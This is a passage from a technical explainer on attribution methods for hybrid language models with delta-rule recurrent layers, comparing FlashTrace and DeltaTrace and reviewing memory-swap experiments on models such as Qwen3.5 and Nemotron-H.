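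The weights can also be used to compute the effect of removing a whole passage, which is the sum of $A_{tj}e'_j$ over the tokens $j$ in the passage. Here $e'_j$ is the write error that token $j$ would have had without the passage's earlier tokens. Only the write errors need recomputing, since cancelling earlier updates does not change the weight of a later one.

### What masking a word also changes

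Most tests of attributions mask words in the text, which changes much more than one update. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) describes a typical DeltaNet layer in which the write strength bypasses the convolution and is computed directly from the vector at the token's own position. If the convolution has width four, masking a one-token word therefore changes the first layer's write strength at one position and its queries, keys and values at up to four. In a gated layer, the decay can also change.

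From the second layer on, the inputs at every later position can change, because the first layer's outputs there have changed. The interaction matrix is then different too. With a circle marking quantities from the masked run,

$$O-O^\circ=A\,(V-V^\circ)+(A-A^\circ)\,V^\circ .$$

The matrix from the original run covers only the first term. The second term includes every case where the masked word helped the model find or keep another word's value.

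Removing a word from the input of a hybrid model also removes it from the attention layers. The remaining attention weights must still sum to one, so the weight the word received goes to other tokens, including whatever replaced it. A word can therefore affect the answer without its information passing through a recurrent memory.

The result of a test also depends on what replaces the token, because a mask token writes to the memory like any other token. Suppose a fourth token reads the three-token memory with the query $(1,0)$ and writes nothing. With $\beta=1$, the output is 30, all of it from the third token. If a mask with value zero and write strength 1 replaces the third token, the output depends on the mask's key. It falls to 0 if the mask keeps the third token's key, $(1,0)$, to 6.4 if the key is $(0.6,\,0.8)$, and to 18.4 if the key is $(0,1)$. Deleting the token avoids this problem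 but moves its neighbours closer together, which changes the position encoding in attention layers and which tokens each convolution combines.

### The dispute over attention weights

The same question arose earlier for softmax attention. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers with a recurrent network followed by one attention layer. The attention weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out, and very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained model would produce them. They trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention, and found this harder than changing the weights text by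 text. On some datasets, uniform weights worked almost as well as learned ones, so learned attention contributed little there. They also argued that an explanation can be plausible and useful without being the only possible one. Both papers' criticisms apply to the interaction matrix. Its weights follow from the model's keys and queries, so arbitrary substitutes are not a fair comparison, but a large weight still may not predict a large effect.

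### FlashTrace and the recurrent layers

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlashTrace, a method for softmax models that traces a long generated answer back to the prompt. It multiplies attention weights by projected values and, using the same rule as ALTI, scores each product by how much closer it brings the sum to the full vector. Pan and colleagues write that these scores measure how much information a token passes on, "rather than a direct causal effect", and they use masking experiments to test whether the scores predict causal importance.

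FlashTrace saves time by explaining many output tokens at once. In softmax attention, a source token's projected value is the same for every output, so the method can add up the attention weights first and multiply by that value once. For an answer of 5,000 tokens, this took less than 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for the fastest baseline. When a model reasons before answering, most of the score goes to the reasoning tokens, so FlashTrace adds a second step that uses those scores as weights and traces the reasoning back to the prompt.

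The RISE metric masks the highest-ranked prompt tokens in 20 steps and averages the model's remaining confidence in its response, so a lower score means that the ranking placed important tokens near the top. MAS adds a penalty when the sizes of the attribution scores do not match the drops in confidence. On MoreHopQA, a set of questions that need several facts, FlashTrace scored 0.128 on RISE and 0.205 on MAS, compared with 0.146 and 0.228 for the best baseline. Without the extra step through the reasoning, its scores were nearly the same, at 0.127 and 0.209.

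Context length probing, one of the baselines, resembles the interaction matrix. It extends the context backward and records how each addition changes the model's prediction, and $A_{tj}v_j$ measures the same thing inside a single head. The probe scored 0.249 on RISE for MoreHopQA, much worse than FlashTrace. However, to save time, it added whole sentences rather than single tokens, so the result is only weak evidence against the interaction matrix's faithfulness.

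Pan and colleagues developed FlashTrace for ordinary transformers and tested it on Qwen3 and Llama. According to its PyPI page, version 0.1.1 of the software requires a model with query, key, value and output projections and position-encoding data for attention, and has been validated on the Qwen2, Qwen3 and Llama families. None of these families uses delta-rule layers, and the published method has no rule for handling them.

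The interaction matrix could supply that rule, although the shortcut would need a change. A Gated DeltaNet layer multiplies its output by a gate and a normalization factor that differ between output positions, so a source's vector is no longer the same for every output. For the value $v_i$ after the convolution and SiLU, the total contribution to a span of outputs is

$$\sum_{\text{heads}}W_o\Big[\Big(\sum_{t\in\text{span}}A_{ti}\,\frac{m_t\odot\lambda}{\rho_t}\Big)\odot v_i\Big].$$

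The inner sum is $A^\top$ times a matrix of gates and scales, and the kernel's backward pass computes such a product without forming $A$. A version of FlashTrace for hybrid models could therefore keep its compute close to linear in the length of the text. It would still set negative scores to zero, which hides the subtractions that are common in delta-rule layers.

### How DeltaTrace splits a change

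*DeltaTrace*, from October 2026, measures the effect of masking instead of trying to predict it. It runs the model twice with the same fixed response, once on the original prompt and once with the chosen source tokens replaced by the end-of-sequence token. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the source tokens, giving each a positive or negative score so that the scores add up to the difference.

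Faithful attribution has to include more than values, as an example with Qwen3.5-9B shows. A passage names the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, and the question refers to "the author of the play". That phrase contains neither name, but it determines which one the model needs. A method that follows only values would tend to miss the phrase.

Ordinary backpropagation uses the slope at the original input, which need not predict a large change correctly. DeltaTrace instead divides the change in an operation's output by the change in its input, so the slope connects the two actual runs. A product needs a further choice because both factors can change. For any product $ab$,

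$$\Delta(ab)=\Delta a\,b+a^\circ\,\Delta b,$$

where $\Delta$ is the original minus the masked run and the circle again marks the masked run. Exchanging the two runs gives another correct split. Applied to each step of Gated DeltaNet, with $\tilde S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}$ for the decayed state and $r_t=\tilde S_tk_t$ for the recalled value, the first split is

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta\tilde S_t&=\alpha_t\,\Delta S_{t-1}+\Delta\alpha_t\,S^\circ_{t-1},\\
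\Delta r_t&=\Delta\tilde S_t\,k_t+\tilde S^\circ_t\,\Delta k_t,\\
\Delta u_t&=\beta_t(\Delta v_t-\Delta r_t)+\Delta\beta_t\,e^\circ_t,\\
\Delta S_t&=\Delta\tilde S_t+\Delta u_t\,k_t^\top+u^\circ_t\,\Delta k_t^\top,\\
\Delta o_t&=\Delta S_t\,q_t+S^\circ_t\,\Delta q_t .
\end{aligned}$$

Each line separates the effects of a value, key, query or gate from changes that arrive through the memory. DeltaTrace applies both splits to the whole recurrence, averages them, and passes the results back through the convolutions, normalizations and earlier layers to the input words.

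If only the values differ between the runs, the terms for keys, queries and gates vanish. This leaves the recurrence applied to $\Delta v$, so $\Delta o_t=\sum_jA_{tj}\Delta v_j$, where $A$ is the interaction matrix. When the keys, queries and gates also differ, the first split still multiplies each $\Delta v_j$ by the original run's $A_{tj}$, and the exchanged split multiplies it by the masked run's $A^\circ_{tj}$. DeltaTrace therefore uses the average of the two interaction matrices for the values and adds separate terms for the keys, queries and gates.

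The averaging also changes how duplicates share the credit. An idealized mask would set every value and write strength to zero but leave the keys and queries alone. With this mask, in a layer without decay, the first split gives token $j$ a score of $A_{tj}v_j$ and the exchanged split gives it $R_{tj}u_j$, which are the two removal orders from the earlier table. The average gives 5 to each of the two tokens that both wrote 10. For the three-token example, it gives 3.525, 4.05 and 12.475, which add up to 20.05. A real end-of-sequence token has its own key and write strength, so actual scores will differ, but they still combine both splits.

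### Results on Qwen3.5-9B

DeltaTrace and FlashTrace both ran on 1,243 examples in 13 tasks with the hybrid model Qwen3.5-9B. In six tasks, the model must find numbers hidden in a long text. In MQ tasks it must give the values of several keys, and in MV tasks several values of one key. In VT tasks it must follow chains of variable assignments, where H is the number of steps and C the number of chains. Recall is the percentage of the annotated evidence that is among the highest-ranked tokens, except for HotpotQA, where it is the percentage of examples in which the method found every supporting fact. Each table cell gives FlashTrace's score, then DeltaTrace's.

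| Task | Recall (higher is better) | RISE (lower is better) | MAS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ, 2 keys | 52.9 / 71.9 | 0.098 / 0.100 | 0.255 / 0.131 |
| MQ, 4 keys | 38.6 / 54.2 | 0.141 / 0.158 | 0.265 / 0.224 |
| MQ, 8 keys | 10.7 / 14.6 | 0.370 / 0.403 | 0.439 / 0.589 |
| MV, 2 values | 60.5 / 83.5 | 0.097 / 0.080 | 0.247 / 0.108 |
| MV, 4 values | 46.2 / 61.4 | 0.128 / 0.113 | 0.254 / 0.151 |
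| MV, 8 values | 22.3 / 26.4 | 0.251 / 0.221 | 0.326 / 0.299 |
| VT, H2-C3 | 67.8 / 94.2 | 0.151 / 0.110 | 0.222 / 0.130 |
| VT, H4-C1 | 69.1 / 71.9 | 0.116 / 0.101 | 0.189 / 0.134 |
| VT, H6-C1 | 83.1 / 97.4 | 0.130 / 0.115 | 0.205 / 0.150 |
| VT, H10-C1 | 81.9 / 94.2 | 0.154 / 0.156 | 0.231 / 0.204 |
| HotpotQA | 58.3 / 95.8 | 0.215 / 0.147 | 0.313 / 0.237 |
| MoreHopQA | not available | 0.209 / 0.143 | 0.289 / 0.200 |
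| MATH | not available | 0.378 / 0.264 | 0.484 / 0.337 |

DeltaTrace had the lower RISE on nine tasks and the lower MAS on twelve. It did worse on RISE in all three MQ tasks and in the longest variable chain, and on both measures when the question asked for eight keys. Yet its recall was higher in every MQ task. Finding the sentences that people marked as evidence therefore differs from finding the words whose removal most affects the model.

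On HotpotQA, DeltaTrace found all the supporting facts in 46 of 48 examples, and FlashTrace did so in 28. The gap is hard to interpret because DeltaTrace does not explain how it applied FlashTrace to the Gated DeltaNet layers. If FlashTrace skipped them, the comparison partly measures the effect of ignoring three quarters of the token-mixing layers.

Results from Qwen3-8B, which has only softmax attention, suggest that much of the advantage does not come from the recurrence. On that model, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on RISE in ten tasks and again lost in the three MQ tasks. The HotpotQA gap was smaller than on the hybrid, at 41 examples to 36, which may reflect the missing recurrent rule on the hybrid. The deletion tests also favour DeltaTrace to some extent because they mask words with the same end-of-sequence token that it uses as its reference. The stored responses came with FlashTrace's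 examples, for which Qwen3-8B had written the reasoning, so the hybrid was scoring another model's text.

None of these experiments ranks tokens by the interaction matrix alone or tests the recurrent layers separately. A useful comparison would keep DeltaTrace's value terms and drop the terms for keys, queries and gates. There appears to be no published deletion test of attributions built directly on a delta-rule interaction matrix. The closest results are for the implicit attention of Mamba, whose recurrence has no write-error term.

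### Removing and swapping recurrent memory

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, intervened directly on the memories of hybrid models. They let a model read a context, then kept only the attention cache or only the recurrent state before asking a question. The table gives results for two models with delta-rule layers. The two retrieval tasks are to look up a value in a small dictionary and an item in a list. The other tasks test whether the model follows an instruction about its language and whether it adopts a described persona.

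| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both | Attention only | Recurrent only | Kimi Linear: both | Attention only | Recurrent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| List item | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Language | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Persona | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

Dropping the recurrent state stops later tokens from reading the context through any delta-rule layer, which is equivalent to deleting the whole block of the interaction matrix that holds contributions from the context to the question and answer. Retrieval still mostly works. A delta-rule head could therefore have a large weight on the correct dictionary entry even though the model can find the answer without that head's contribution. A large weight on an instruction such as "Answer only in French" is more likely to matter, at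 least in these tasks.

*Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports a similar division in Qwen3.5. Removing attention did more damage to answering questions from a text, while removing the recurrent layers did more damage to predicting ordinary prose.

A full attention cache does not normally occur with an empty recurrent state, so some of the damage could come from the mismatch. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. The two contexts had different dictionaries and specified different languages. In Qwen3.5-4B, every answer took its value from the attention cache and its language from the recurrent state. This is stronger evidence because both memories came from normal runs.

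The recurrent state still holds some information about individual words. When the context listed words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", Qwen3.5-4B with only its recurrent state classified the absent word "sleep" as listed in 87% of cases, compared with 10% for unrelated absent words. One possible reason is that related words have overlapping keys or values, so the memory returns a mixture, but the experiment did not examine keys or individual heads. It also moved the convolution's stored inputs together with the recurrent state, so it cannot isolate the effect of the interaction matrix.

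Anyone repeating such an experiment should check that the restored state reaches the model. Afendulev and colleagues found that many public implementations use a restored state only when tokens arrive one at a time. If the question arrives as a block, the code starts from an empty memory without reporting an error. In one model, restoring the state changed no output scores until they fed in the question token by token. The largest change was then 12.1.

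### Changing one stored fact

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, made a more precise change. Their models read stories containing sentences such as "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden", then answered where the ball was. The question does not mention Alice, so the model must first work out her name and then use it to look up the place.

In hybrids that alternate recurrent and attention layers, recurrent layers carried the name forward and an attention layer usually used it to look up the place. On one task, attention accounted for 95% of that lookup in Nemotron-H. A recurrent layer can therefore be essential because it prepares a lookup that attention performs later. The recurrent layer's interaction matrix could correctly show where the name came from while giving little weight to the place that becomes the answer.

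Kale and colleagues then replaced the memories of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with memories from another story in which Alice and Bob had exchanged places. They compared the effect with that of a control story without the exchange, and kept the final token's vector entering these layers the same. In four of seven hybrids, the odds shifted toward Alice's new place by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. The effect was largest in Nemotron-H, where the odds shifted this way in all 200 stories. Exchanging two places irrelevant to the question multiplied the odds by only 1.06.

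These layers use Mamba-2 memories, so each read is a sum of stored values weighted by the entries of Mamba-2's interaction matrix. Changing the value stored under a key should therefore change the value a layer returns. To test whether the key was what mattered, Kale and colleagues moved the facts to different rows but kept each person's place the same. The place stored under Alice's name gained on the one in her old row by a factor of 1.9 in Nemotron-H and 1.4 in Granite-4.0-H-Small, another hybrid.

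This is the best evidence so far that the reads described by an implicit attention matrix can influence a hybrid's answer, though the influence was limited. In normal runs, the swap changed the odds but not the top answer, because attention had already put the original answer well ahead. When the researchers skipped the last attention layer's update in Nemotron-H, the new place replaced the original as the top answer in 22 percentage points more of the stories. Two other hybrids with Mamba-2 memories showed no such read, and neither did Nemotron-H when the answers were room numbers instead of places.

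Kale and colleagues' finding does not conflict with the zero retrieval scores in Afendulev and colleagues' experiment, which removed the attention cache and counted correct answers. Kale and colleagues left attention in place and measured smaller shifts in probability. A memory can contain usable facts even if the model cannot answer from it alone.

Kale and colleagues did not try the swap on delta-rule layers, where changing an early value would also change what later tokens write. The same experiment can't be repeated in Qwen3-Next or Kimi K3, because both end with an attention layer and so have no delta-rule layers after it. A test in those models would have to change the memory of an earlier layer and separate the change's direct effect on the answer from its effect on later attention.
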